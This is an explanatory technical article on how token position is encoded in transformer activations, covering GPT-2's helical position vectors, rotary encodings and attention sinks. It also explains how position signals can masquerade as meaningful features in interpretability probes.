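# Position signals mistaken for meaning in transformer residual streams

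## How a transformer is told where a token stands, and how its activations are read

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, revises that list layer by layer, and predicts the next piece from the result. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks and try to find out what the numbers represent, such as that a sentence is false or that the model is about to refuse a request. The numbers also encode how far into the text each piece is. Many interesting properties occur at predictable places in a text, so a method that detects only position can appear to detect one of these properties.

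### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It is small enough for outsiders to study its internals, and most of the early evidence on position comes from it. A token's index is its position in the input, counted from 0. In "when the dog bites the man", "the" occurs at indices 1 and 4, and the model looks up the same vector for both. This vector is the token's embedding, and it has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2.

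From there on each token keeps a running vector, its residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take this view from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and write a layer as two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_0^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

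Here $x_i^l$ is the vector, called an activation, of the token at index $i$ after layer $l$. FFN is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, so attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever enters it early stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

An attention block consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the tokens' vectors by trained matrices to get a query and a key for every token. It scores a pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ by the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, scaled down by a constant. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at $i$ is the weighted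 average of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by one more trained matrix.

Models that write text from left to right also have a causal mask, which sets each token's attention weights on all later tokens to zero. Without the mask, the model could copy those later tokens during training instead of predicting them.

### What attention can and cannot tell about order

Without the mask, attention by itself cannot register word order. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this by stacking the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and shuffling the rows with a permutation matrix $P$. The queries $Q = XW^Q$ become $PQ$ and the keys become $PK$, so the table of scores $S$ becomes $PSP^\top$, which holds the same scores in rearranged cells. Softmax works row by row, so the weights $A$ become $PAP^\top$. Multiplying them by the shuffled values gives $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, the old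 output in the new order. The vector for "dog" is therefore identical in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and the feed-forward networks cannot make it differ because they process one token at a time.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested the effect of removing position information from a model that attends in both directions and is trained to fill in blanks in text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates that would make the guess as hard. It was 4.06 with trained position vectors and 147 with no position information.

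With a causal mask, however, attention does depend on order, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves. The simplest example is a head that gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. At index $i$ the head averages $i+1$ vectors, so the first token's share of the average is $1/(i+1)$. If the first token's vector is recognisable, a later layer can work out $i$ from that share. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that left-to-right models count preceding tokens in a similar way. These models perform almost as well without an explicit position encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 13.10 without one and 13.05 with learned position vectors.

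Position information can emerge even without training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that averages at neighbouring indices are similar because they share nearly all their terms. They scored how often a nearer token has the more similar vector, where chance is roughly 0.5. In six-layer networks with random weights, on strings of digits, the score rose from 0.49 at the embeddings to 0.97 after the first layer. The effect disappeared only when the initial weights were much larger than usual. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for a frozen random network with random vectors as input, where position was easier to recover when the network had more layers. These networks are tiny or untrained, but the argument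 depends on little beyond the mask, which left-to-right language models have whatever their encoding.

### Two ways of supplying order

In practice designers supply order explicitly. GPT-2 adds a vector at the input,

$$h = \text{token embedding} + \text{position vector},$$

with one trained position vector for each of its 1,024 possible indices (in three dimensions they trace out a helix). Most current models, Llama and Qwen among them, use a rotary encoding instead. Inside each attention head it rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to token index, so that position affects a score only through the distance between the two tokens, and it adds nothing to the residual stream. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note that derives both schemes, observes that the added vector makes it easy for attention to capture patterns tied to absolute place, since every index has a vector of its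 own.

So position is in GPT-2's residual stream from the outset, whereas in a rotary model it has to get there by some indirect route. How much of it is there in later layers? Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran 6,400 texts through several models and split the activation at index $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

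The first part, $\mu$, is the average activation over all texts and indices. The positional component $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at index $t$, minus $\mu$; $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all indices of text $c$, minus $\mu$; and the last part is whatever remains. Song and Zhong compared the positional component with the whole activations (after subtracting $\mu$), measuring each along the direction in which it is strongest. On ordinary web text, the ratio of the positional measurement to the whole averaged 0.84 over the layers of GPT-2 and 0.14 over those of Llama 2, which uses rotary position embeddings. This difference is a reason not to assume that warnings about GPT-2 apply equally to current models.

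### Four tools for reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from a model's activations, while the model stays frozen. A linear probe computes one weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, and predicts "yes" when the sum is positive. If activations from true and false sentences form two clouds of points, the probe is a flat sheet between the clouds, and $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the sheet. A probe can use a difference along $w$ that is small compared with everything else in the activation, as long as the difference is consistent, so Llama 2's 0.14 does not rule out a probe that relies on position.

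Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component or PC1, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to PC1, and so on. If the activations form a cigar-shaped cloud, PC1 runs along its length. PC1 reflects whatever changes the activations most, even if that isn't what the researcher wants to study.

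The k-means algorithm sorts activations into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ randomly placed centers, assigns each activation to the nearest center, and then moves each center to the mean of its assigned activations. It repeats the last two steps until the centers stop moving. The researcher then reads the texts that produced a group's activations and names the group.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. It works like a recipe: the shelf holds thousands of ingredients, and any one dish takes a handful. In the standard form that Ferrando and colleagues give, the amount of each ingredient is

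$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}\big((h - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sum of the amounts, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. One direction together with its amount is a latent. To label a latent, people (or another language model) usually look at the passages where its amount is largest.

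The researcher fixes a probe's label beforehand by choosing the training examples, while someone using the other tools assigns a label afterwards by reading the results. A position signal can be mistaken for meaning at either stage.

### The position confound

Suppose a researcher has a few hundred reasoning traces, each 1,000 tokens long, and labels the last 100 tokens of each as "conclusion". She trains a linear probe on them, and it classifies every token correctly in held-out traces. Its direction $w$ may represent concluding. It could equally be a direction along which activations increase steadily with token index, with $b$ placing the threshold near index 900. Distinguishing the two requires other texts. A probe that tracks index would fail to label a conclusion in the opening sentence of a news story, and would wrongly label token 950 of a shopping list as one. A direction that seems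 to represent "suspicion" could also be tracking position if the transcripts used to find it express doubts only after many pages of evidence.

A position confound is a correlation between token index and the property under study that lets a method succeed without detecting the property.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes that use a model's activations to sort the tokens of a reasoning trace into ten bins, from the first tenth of the trace to the last. The probes succeeded, though less well on longer traces. The paper presents the quantity as reasoning progress, but the labels record only relative position. If the traces don't differ much in length, token index would predict much of the label. A probe for anything that tends to fall in the last bin, such as a conclusion, could rely on the same signal.

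### Decodable, explanatory, used

People who say that a direction "is just position" may mean any of the following, and they often slide from one to another:

- Position is decodable: a probe can predict token index from the activations.
- Position explains the result: the method succeeded because of the correlation with token index, and would fail on data without it.
- The model uses position: the information makes a difference to what the model predicts.

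A token's index is easy to decode from a transformer's activations. Haviv and colleagues trained a small network to guess the index, from 0 to 1,023, and by the middle layers it did about as well on their model without positional encoding as on the one with learned position vectors. The index can be recovered even from random networks, so we learn very little about a particular finding by showing that the activations behind it contain the index.

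To show that position explains a result, one has to compare the method with a classifier that uses only position. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ROM* for a signal that could easily be confused with position, the point at which a reasoning model has reached a correct solution but continues needlessly. They took the last 20 tokens before that point and the first 20 after it from 61 answers to mathematics problems. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B, a rotary model, distinguished before from after with 85.9% accuracy. A classifier using only position did no better than chance, partly because the two windows are adjacent and the point falls at different places in different answers. But the probe also did about as well after they statistically removed position from the activations, so position is a poor explanation here, even if it can be decoded.

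Wang and colleagues encountered a similar confound elsewhere. Of the 284 answers they used to train their full detector, 273 were correct at the first attempt, so the detector could have done well by counting attempts. They added constructed traces in which a wrong attempt comes before the right one.

A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe an activation in a paragraph and another to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Doing this for every token takes a lot of compute, so *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict which tokens of a chat transcript would yield a paragraph about a threat, such as a prompt injection (text that tries to replace the model's task with another). It compared thirteen signals from the model's own computation with a baseline that used token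 index, transcript length and the parts of the chat format. The baseline beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Each dataset puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the chat format contributed to the baseline's performance, so the result isn't due to token index alone. The paragraphs also reflected content, since on one dataset tokens inside the injected text received a paragraph about the threat 13 to 66 times as often as tokens outside it.

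A probe cannot show whether the model uses position. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe on the activations of an already trained model, so the probe's accuracy does not show what the model does with the information. He cites experiments in which a probe found a property that was of no use for the model's task. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change something and observe the output. Haviv and colleagues picked a token, shuffled the tokens before it, and saw the model's average loss on it (its prediction error) rise from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it has acquired. The model certainly depends on the order of the context, which is available to it only through the mask. But shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the chosen token's own index unchanged, so the experiment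 does not show that the model uses the index their probe had predicted.

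## Learned position vectors: the helix and what remains of it in later layers

GPT-2's position vectors are part of its published weights, so anyone can download and plot them. They form a table with 1,024 rows, one per token index, and 768 columns in GPT-2 small, the smallest version. Training arranged the rows in a helix. A person designing the table by hand might instead number the positions in one column and set the other 767 to zero to avoid disturbing the token embeddings. The 1,024 points would then lie on a straight line. Most current models have no such table, but much of what researchers know about position inside transformers comes from this one.

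### The helix

In GPT-2 small, three principal components account for about 90% of the variance of the position vectors. Plotted along these components, the vectors form a helix, with the earliest positions at one end and the latest at the other.

The same plot for nine GPT-2 models (four sizes from OpenAI and five that Stanford trained on a public collection of web text) shows a clear helix in eight. The helix is much harder to see in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. OpenAI's helices fray at the early end, because the vectors for the first hundred or so indices are spaced further apart and lie partly outside the three dimensions that suit the rest. Repeating the analysis without those vectors removes the fraying. The helix therefore describes index 500 better than index 20, and an experiment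 on short prompts mostly uses the frayed part.

The vectors for indices 0 and 1023 don't lie on the curve. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) computed the variance of the numbers within each position vector of GPT-2 small. It is nearly constant across the table, except for an exceptionally high value at index 0 and a very low one at index 1023. They suspect that the last vector is undertrained. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so at index 1023 there was no next token to predict during training. The causal mask also prevented earlier tokens from using that vector, so it would have had no effect on the training loss. The explanation for index 0 is different, since the first token has a special role in GPT-2's attention.

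### The formula and what follows from it

An ideal helix has the formula

$$p_t = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; ct),$$

where $r$ is the radius, $\omega$ is the angle the curve turns per token, and $c$ is the distance it climbs per token. The squared distance between the vectors for indices $s$ and $t$ is

$$|p_s-p_t|^2 = r^2\big[(\cos\omega s-\cos\omega t)^2+(\sin\omega s-\sin\omega t)^2\big]+c^2(s-t)^2.$$

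Multiplying out the squares and using $\cos^2 x+\sin^2 x=1$ and $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$ gives

$$|p_s-p_t|^2 = 2r^2\big[1-\cos\omega(s-t)\big]+c^2(s-t)^2.$$

Only the offset $s-t$ appears on the right. Indices 3 and 5 are exactly as far apart as indices 900 and 902.

The distance doesn't grow steadily with the offset, though. Suppose the helix has $r=1$ and $c=0.01$ and makes a full turn every 100 tokens. Two tokens 50 places apart are on opposite sides of the coil, and their squared distance is $4+0.25=4.25$. Two tokens 100 places apart are on the same side, one loop above the other, and their squared distance is $0+1=1$. So a method that groups activations by similarity could put index 200 with index 300 and leave out index 250.

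The formula also explains why a single column of the table looks like a sine wave, which people had noticed before anyone plotted the helix. Each of the 768 columns is approximately a weighted sum of the three helix coordinates, plus a constant. With weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the sum is

$$\alpha r\cos\omega t+\beta r\sin\omega t+\gamma ct = A\cos(\omega t-\varphi)+\gamma ct, \qquad A=r\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

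A cosine and a sine of the same frequency add up to one shifted wave, so every column is a wave of the same frequency on top of a slope. The columns differ in the height of the wave, its starting point and the steepness of the slope.

### Position vectors and token embeddings are nearly orthogonal

GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token's embedding, and different pairs of vectors can have the same sum, just as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 both equal 7. If "cat" at index 3 and "apple" at index 6 had almost the same sum, no later layer could distinguish them. This can't happen if the two kinds of vector lie in orthogonal spaces (at right angles to each other). In the hand-designed table, for example, position has its own column, so both parts can be recovered from the sum.

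GPT-2's position vectors are nearly at right angles to its token embeddings. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the largest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any position vector is 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. That maximum belongs to a glitch token, a vocabulary entry on which a model behaves erratically. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average covariance between position vectors and token embeddings is 46 times smaller than the average variance of the token embeddings.

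Small cosines between position vectors and token embeddings are weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because two random vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.04. Comparing the whole spaces gives better evidence. About 30 directions capture the position vectors very well, and these largely coincide with the directions in which the token embeddings vary least. The main position directions are also concentrated in roughly 40 of the 768 columns, which is surprisingly close to what an engineer would do by reserving a column for position. Nobody has a good explanation for this concentration.

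Orthogonality keeps position and token identity separate for the model, but it doesn't protect a researcher from the position confound. A linear probe can pick up position more easily when token identity barely interferes with it.

### Why a helix?

The most popular explanation is that heads often need the token a fixed number of places back. On a helix, one operation does this for the whole text. The identities

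$$\cos\omega(t-N)=\cos\omega N\cos\omega t+\sin\omega N\sin\omega t,$$
$$\sin\omega(t-N)=\cos\omega N\sin\omega t-\sin\omega N\cos\omega t$$

show that the first two coordinates of $p_{t-N}$ are a fixed rotation of the first two coordinates of $p_t$. The third coordinate only needs a shift of $-cN$. Neither the rotation nor the shift depends on $t$, so a head could in principle store "look back $N$ tokens" once in its query and key matrices and apply it at index 50 and at index 800.

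But a straight line would allow this too, with the shift alone. One suggestion is that the curve coils because training keeps the vectors fairly short. If 1,024 points have to stay a minimum distance apart, the curve through them has to be long, and a long curve only fits into a small region if it curls up.

Another suggestion involves layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size before it enters an attention block or feed-forward network. If the position vectors lay on a straight line through the origin, so that $p_t=t\cdot v$ for some fixed $v$, they would differ only in length, and the rescaling, applied to them alone, would make them identical. Vectors on a coil differ in direction, and the rescaling preserves those differences.

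Gibson gives a related reason for keeping the lengths constant. He finds that after the first 100 indices the lengths vary only moderately in GPT-2 small, medium and large. Ignoring constants, the first attention layer receives $(e+p_t)/|e+p_t|$ for a token with embedding $e$ at index $t$. Since the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, Pythagoras gives

$$|e+p_t|\approx\sqrt{|e|^2+|p_t|^2}.$$

If $|p_t|$ is the same at every index, so are the divisor and the size of the token's own contribution. If $|e|=3$ and $|p_t|$ instead doubled from 4 to 8 over the length of a text, the divisor would rise from 5 to about 8.5, and the same token's contribution would shrink from 0.6 at the start to 0.35 at the end.

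These explanations are plausible but unproven, and they are less convincing because not every model with learned position vectors ends up with a helix. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity between position vectors at every distance. In GPT-2 the similarity rises and falls periodically, as expected from a helix. In OPT, a family of models trained on general text, the 350-million-parameter version has the same periodic pattern, but the 125-million-parameter version and the larger ones don't. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the smaller models have a periodic pattern, but in the 6.7-billion-parameter version the similarity tends to simply fall with distance.

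The training data also matters. Luo and Love looked at copies of GPT-2 small trained on neuroscience articles with the text running forwards, backwards or in scrambled order. In all three, unlike in the original GPT-2, similarity declines weakly over about 450 tokens, then dips below zero and returns to it. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help the models or are an artifact of training.

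The original transformer of 2017 added fixed, hand-designed position vectors made of sines and cosines at many frequencies. In *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, Halvdansson (2025) found that learned position vectors differ substantially from these fixed ones. The ideal GPT-2 helix has a single frequency and a slope. ALBERT, a family of models that attend in both directions, is closer to the 2017 design, since its position vectors contain several pairs of waves at different frequencies.

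Principal component analysis can produce sine-like components from smooth data, but that doesn't account for the pattern here, because the pattern also appears in single columns and in plain cosine similarities.

How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that in word embedding models this kind of symmetry governs shapes such as the circle of calendar months and the smooth curve of historical years. The same argument might work for position vectors if the usefulness of one token for predicting another depended mainly on the distance between them, but the proof covers only word vectors and would still have to be extended.

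### What the attention heads do with it

Kamoda and colleagues worked out from the weights alone how position affects GPT-2's first attention layer. The input there is still a simple sum of token embedding and position vector, so the score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ can be multiplied out. Leaving out the rescaling, it is

$$(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top + b\,(e_j+p_j)^\top,$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices and $b$ comes from a trained constant in the query. This expands into six terms, two of which contain position and nothing else. The term $b\,p_j^\top$ rises almost linearly with $j$. Since the mask hides everything after $i$, a steady rise favours the most recent tokens. The term $p_i W p_j^\top$ goes up and down like a wave and is also high close to $i$. The two terms look like the climb and the turn of the helix, read separately.

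The position terms, added together and put through the softmax, concentrate attention on nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues checked this in the first layer, on web text at index 500. One head behaved as the position terms predict. Another mostly attended to the current token, because its bias toward identical tokens was stronger than the effect of position.

Some heads need more precision than that. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, which helps the model copy phrases it has seen earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads give more attention on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance. It seems that a head could find the previous token by stepping back one place along the helix from the current index.

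Evidence against this comes from dividing the position vectors into groups of ten neighbours and replacing each vector with its group's average. Ten tokens in a row then have identical position vectors, so stepping back one place should fail most of the time. Yet GPT-2's output hardly changes, and neither do the attention patterns of its main previous-token heads. Groups of 20 still work, and performance only starts to break down with groups of 50 or 100.

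Within a group, the order has to come from the causal mask. Some early heads average over all earlier tokens, and later heads can read the order from those averages. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers, while leaving the position vectors intact, disrupts the most precise previous-token head, which is in the next layer.

One can isolate the position signal in GPT-2's later layers by giving the model a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average activation. The word is the same everywhere, so whatever still varies must come from position. The choice of word makes almost no difference. After the first two layers, the result is again a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original (the angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees). But it is a different helix, so using a position direction fitted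 to GPT-2's input vectors to read the index a few layers later would give wrong answers.

The early previous-token heads depend on this second helix. Averaging it in groups of ten badly damages them, although averaging the input vectors the same way was harmless. The heads appear to work by elimination. Their scores increase with index near the current token, the mask removes all later tokens, and the heads score down any token that resembles the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. This also explains why they make a mistake when the same word occurs twice in a row. The previous token then resembles the current one, so the heads score it down too.

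### Separating position from content in later layers

Repeating one word isolates position well, but nobody studies truthfulness or refusal on a text that says "hello" a thousand times. Song and Zhong's decomposition works on ordinary texts. It splits an activation into the overall average $\mu$, the positional component $\text{pos}_t$, a component $\text{ctx}_c$ for the text and a remainder $\text{resid}_{c,t}$. (Despite the name, this last part has no special connection with the residual stream. All four parts are pieces of a residual-stream activation.)

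For an example, take two texts of three tokens each and look at just one of the 768 numbers in each activation:

| | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Text B | 7 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 11 | 13 | 10 |

The overall average $\mu$ is 10. Subtracting it from the bottom row gives the positional component, which is −4, 1 and 3 for the three indices. Subtracting it from the right-hand column gives $\text{ctx}_c$, which is −2 for text A and 2 for text B. At index 1 of text B, the activation is 14 = 10 + 1 + 2 + 1, where the final 1 is a leftover specific to that token in that text. The leftovers are 1, −1 and 0 for text A, and −1, 1 and 0 for text B.

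In real models, $\text{ctx}_c$ mostly reflects the topic of the text, and Song and Zhong found that texts on similar topics have similar $\text{ctx}_c$. The term $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ mostly reflects the identity of the individual token and how it fits into its sentence. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a coarser decomposition for more recent language models, with a positional vector for each index and a single "semantic vector" for everything else.

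A weakness of the method is that the positional component contains anything the texts have in common at a given index, whether or not it has to do with position. If all the texts were emails, the average at index 0 would contain something about greetings. But the positional component persisted when Song and Zhong repeated the analysis on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which have no greetings or conclusions, so most of it must come from the model and not from habits of writing.

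Song and Zhong estimate that on web text, GPT-2's positional component occupies about 11 of 768 dimensions, averaged over the layers. This is more than the helix's three dimensions, presumably because the estimate also counts weaker directions. The component is a smooth curve, often a spiral, and is nearly orthogonal to the topic component. So position and content remain largely separate in GPT-2's later layers, as they are in its input, at least when "content" means a text's topic.

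BLOOM scored 0.30 on their measure of the positional component's strength, compared with 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2. BLOOM is a multilingual model that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens, and like Llama 2 it has no position vectors. The measure ignores all but the strongest direction, and the rest of an activation may be mostly content, so a ratio of 0.84 doesn't mean that 84% of the activation is position. The three models also differ in size and training data, so their position encodings may not explain the whole gap. Still, we would expect this order if adding a vector at the input were the most direct way to get position into the stream.

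The positional component collapses in the last layers, probably because the final activation is used to predict the next token, and a token's index helps little with that prediction. The strength of a position confound in GPT-2 therefore depends on the layer, and a result from the middle layers may not hold in the last ones.

### Why copying is not the whole explanation

Position lasts through many layers in GPT-2, and the layers seem to do more than carry the input position vector along in the residual stream. If they only carried it, its share should shrink as they add other material, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio that averages 0.84 over the layers. Copying would also preserve the original helix, but the helix after two layers is a different curve. Nor can copying explain position signals in BLOOM and Llama 2, which have no position vector to copy.

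The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the attention sink, GPT-2's tendency to give the first token a large share of attention whatever the text says. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) used 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In most of the later layers, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56% of their attention on average. Replacing the first token's position vector with the second token's reduced this to 2%. Erasing the first token's embedding but keeping its position vector had almost no effect. So the sink depends on position and not on which word comes first.

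They then tested which form of the position vector the later layers depend on. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the raw vector $p$ into approximately

$$p+\text{FFN}(p),$$

which for the first token has extremely large values in a few coordinates. They took the activations after this network and exchanged the raw position vectors of the first two tokens. The first token still received 56% of the attention. When they exchanged the transformed vectors instead, its share dropped to 4%. Later layers in GPT-2 thus find the start of the text through something the first layer has built, and the original position vector, though still in the sum, isn't what they respond to. The main limitation is that index 0 is the oddest index in the table, so one shouldn't assume that the layers treat index 400 in the same way.

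The component at index 0 is so extreme that it can distort an analysis of all the others, which is why it makes sense to look at the first token separately.

Song and Zhong prove a theorem that helps explain why the positional component takes up so few dimensions. It concerns the table of inner products $\text{pos}_s\cdot\text{pos}_t$ for all pairs of indices. If the entries change smoothly with $s$ and $t$, a combination of a few slow waves reproduces the table with a small error, which shrinks as the table gets smoother or more waves are allowed. A table made from a few waves has low rank, so the vectors behind it lie close to a low-dimensional space. A smooth positional component therefore has to be approximately low-dimensional and built from slow waves, whatever the texts are about.

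The theorem assumes that position vectors are smooth. It doesn't prove that training makes them smooth, or that they form a helix, which is only one of many curves that can be built from slow waves. Smoothness does seem natural for language, since moving a phrase by one token rarely changes its meaning, but training may not produce smooth vectors even if they would be useful to a model.

### Learned position vectors today

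Learned position vectors fell out of use partly because they limit text length. GPT-2 has no vector for index 1024, so it cannot process a text longer than 1,024 tokens. Luo and Love point out that the rotary encodings of current models extend to longer texts more easily. There is no reason to expect GPT-2's helix to appear in a rotary model, or a position direction from GPT-2 to work there.

Some of this reasoning may also apply to position signals that a model computes itself, such as the number of the current sentence. Gibson argues that layer normalisation favours keeping these signals at a constant length too.

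## Rotary encodings: how absolute position enters a stream it is never added to

In a rotary model such as Llama, the word "dog" enters the residual stream as the same vector at index 3 and at index 3,000. The encoding acts only on attention scores, based on the distance between two tokens. Even so, activations in rotary models differ systematically between early and late tokens.

### The rotary formula

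A head splits its query and its key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at index $m$, it rotates pair number $l$ by the angle $m\theta_l$, which means multiplying the pair by

$$R(m\theta_l)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta_l & -\sin m\theta_l\\ \sin m\theta_l & \cos m\theta_l\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta_l=b^{-2l/d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head, $l$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$, and $b$ is a constant called the base, which was 10,000 in the original design. Each pair turns at its own speed. With $d=128$ and $b=10{,}000$, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

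Suppose one pair turns by 30 degrees per token, and before rotation the query's pair is (2, 0) and the key's is (3, 0).

| Query index | Key index | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | (−1.73, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 105 | 103 | (0, −2) | (−2.60, −1.5) | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | (−1.73, 1) | (1.5, 2.60) | 0 |

The first two rows have the same offset and score, although their rotated vectors are quite different. In the third row the offset is 3, so the rotated vectors are at right angles and the score is 0.

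This works for any pair of vectors, because turning one by $m\theta$ and the other by $n\theta$ changes the angle between them by $(n-m)\theta$. In matrix form $R(m\theta)^\top R(n\theta)=R((n-m)\theta)$, so

$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big)=q^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k.$$

Adding up all the pairs gives the score of a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ as a sum of waves:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_l A_l\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l\big),$$

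where $A_l$ is the product of the two pairs' lengths and $\varphi_l$ depends on the angle between them before rotation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, use this form to explain heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. In such heads the unrotated queries and keys are almost the same for every token, so $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ are nearly constant and the score is a function of the offset alone. Qwen2.5-7B has heads of this sort for offsets of 0, 1 and 2, and others for offsets above 500. They behave the same way on random prompts.

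Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unrotated dimensions compare content without regard to position.

The proof takes $q$ and $k$ as given, but the model computes them from the residual stream. If the stream at index 500 differs systematically from the stream at index 5, the scores will differ too. The rotation does not change the values, the vectors a head averages to form its output. Position can therefore enter the stream only through the attention weights.

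### How the causal mask lets absolute position in

Suppose the scores really do depend only on the offset, so that the score is some function $f(i-j)$. With a causal mask, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp f(i-j)}{\sum_{d=0}^{i}\exp f(d)}.$$

The numerator depends on the offset, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so it depends on the absolute index of the query. For example, if $\exp f(d)$ halves with every step back, a token's weight on itself is 1 at index 0, 0.67 at index 1, 0.57 at index 2 and practically 0.5 from index 10 onwards. Only the first few tokens are therefore easy to distinguish by this weight. Heads that spread their attention more evenly stay sensitive to position at later indices, but even with equal weights, moving from index 900 to 901 changes each weight by only about 0.1%.

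Position also enters through the first token, which can attend only to itself. The softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the score, so its activation at every layer is a fixed function of its embedding. Llama and Mistral put the same special start token before every input, so the first token's activation at each layer is the same in every text. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri compared this activation across eight prompts and found no variation at any layer they measured.

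This vector is also very long. In Llama-3.2-3B its length is 1.13 at the embedding, about 20 after the first layer and 593 by layer 5. It stays near that length through most of the network, then falls to 248 at the end. In the middle layers it is about 14 times as long as a typical activation later in the text. Such lengths come from extreme values called massive activations, which cause separate problems for sparse autoencoders.

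When a later token attends to the first token, it adds a multiple of this constant vector to its own stream. The first token can therefore supply the recognisable vector that Haviv and colleagues' counting conjecture requires.

### Attention sinks in rotary models

GPT-2's attention sink depends on the position vector at index 0, but rotary models have no such vector. Ruscio and colleagues argue that in rotary models the sink follows a particular token. When they moved the start token to index 8, the average attention it received from later tokens, in the head where this was highest, was 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. When they replaced Llama's start token with a random uncommon word, the attention to index 0 dropped below 0.05.

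Their other results are less clear. With the start token at index 8, index 0 in Llama still received 0.59 of the attention in its strongest head. In Mistral, index 0 received 0.27 with the start token in place and less than 0.40 with a random word there, so we can't tell whether the replacement had any effect. Qwen has no start token, and in some heads its first token receives nearly all the attention, whatever that token is. So the start token attracts attention wherever it is, but being first in the text also seems to increase the attention a token receives.

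The sink holds no information about the text's topic. When the sink is the first token, this is because the mask blocks its access to the rest of the text. But it can still pass on its own identity. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen 300 prompts that differed only in the first token and examined what the sink-reading heads wrote at index 64. In two heads of layer 5, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the output's main direction. So when two sets of prompts open with different words, some of that difference is likely to appear far into the text.

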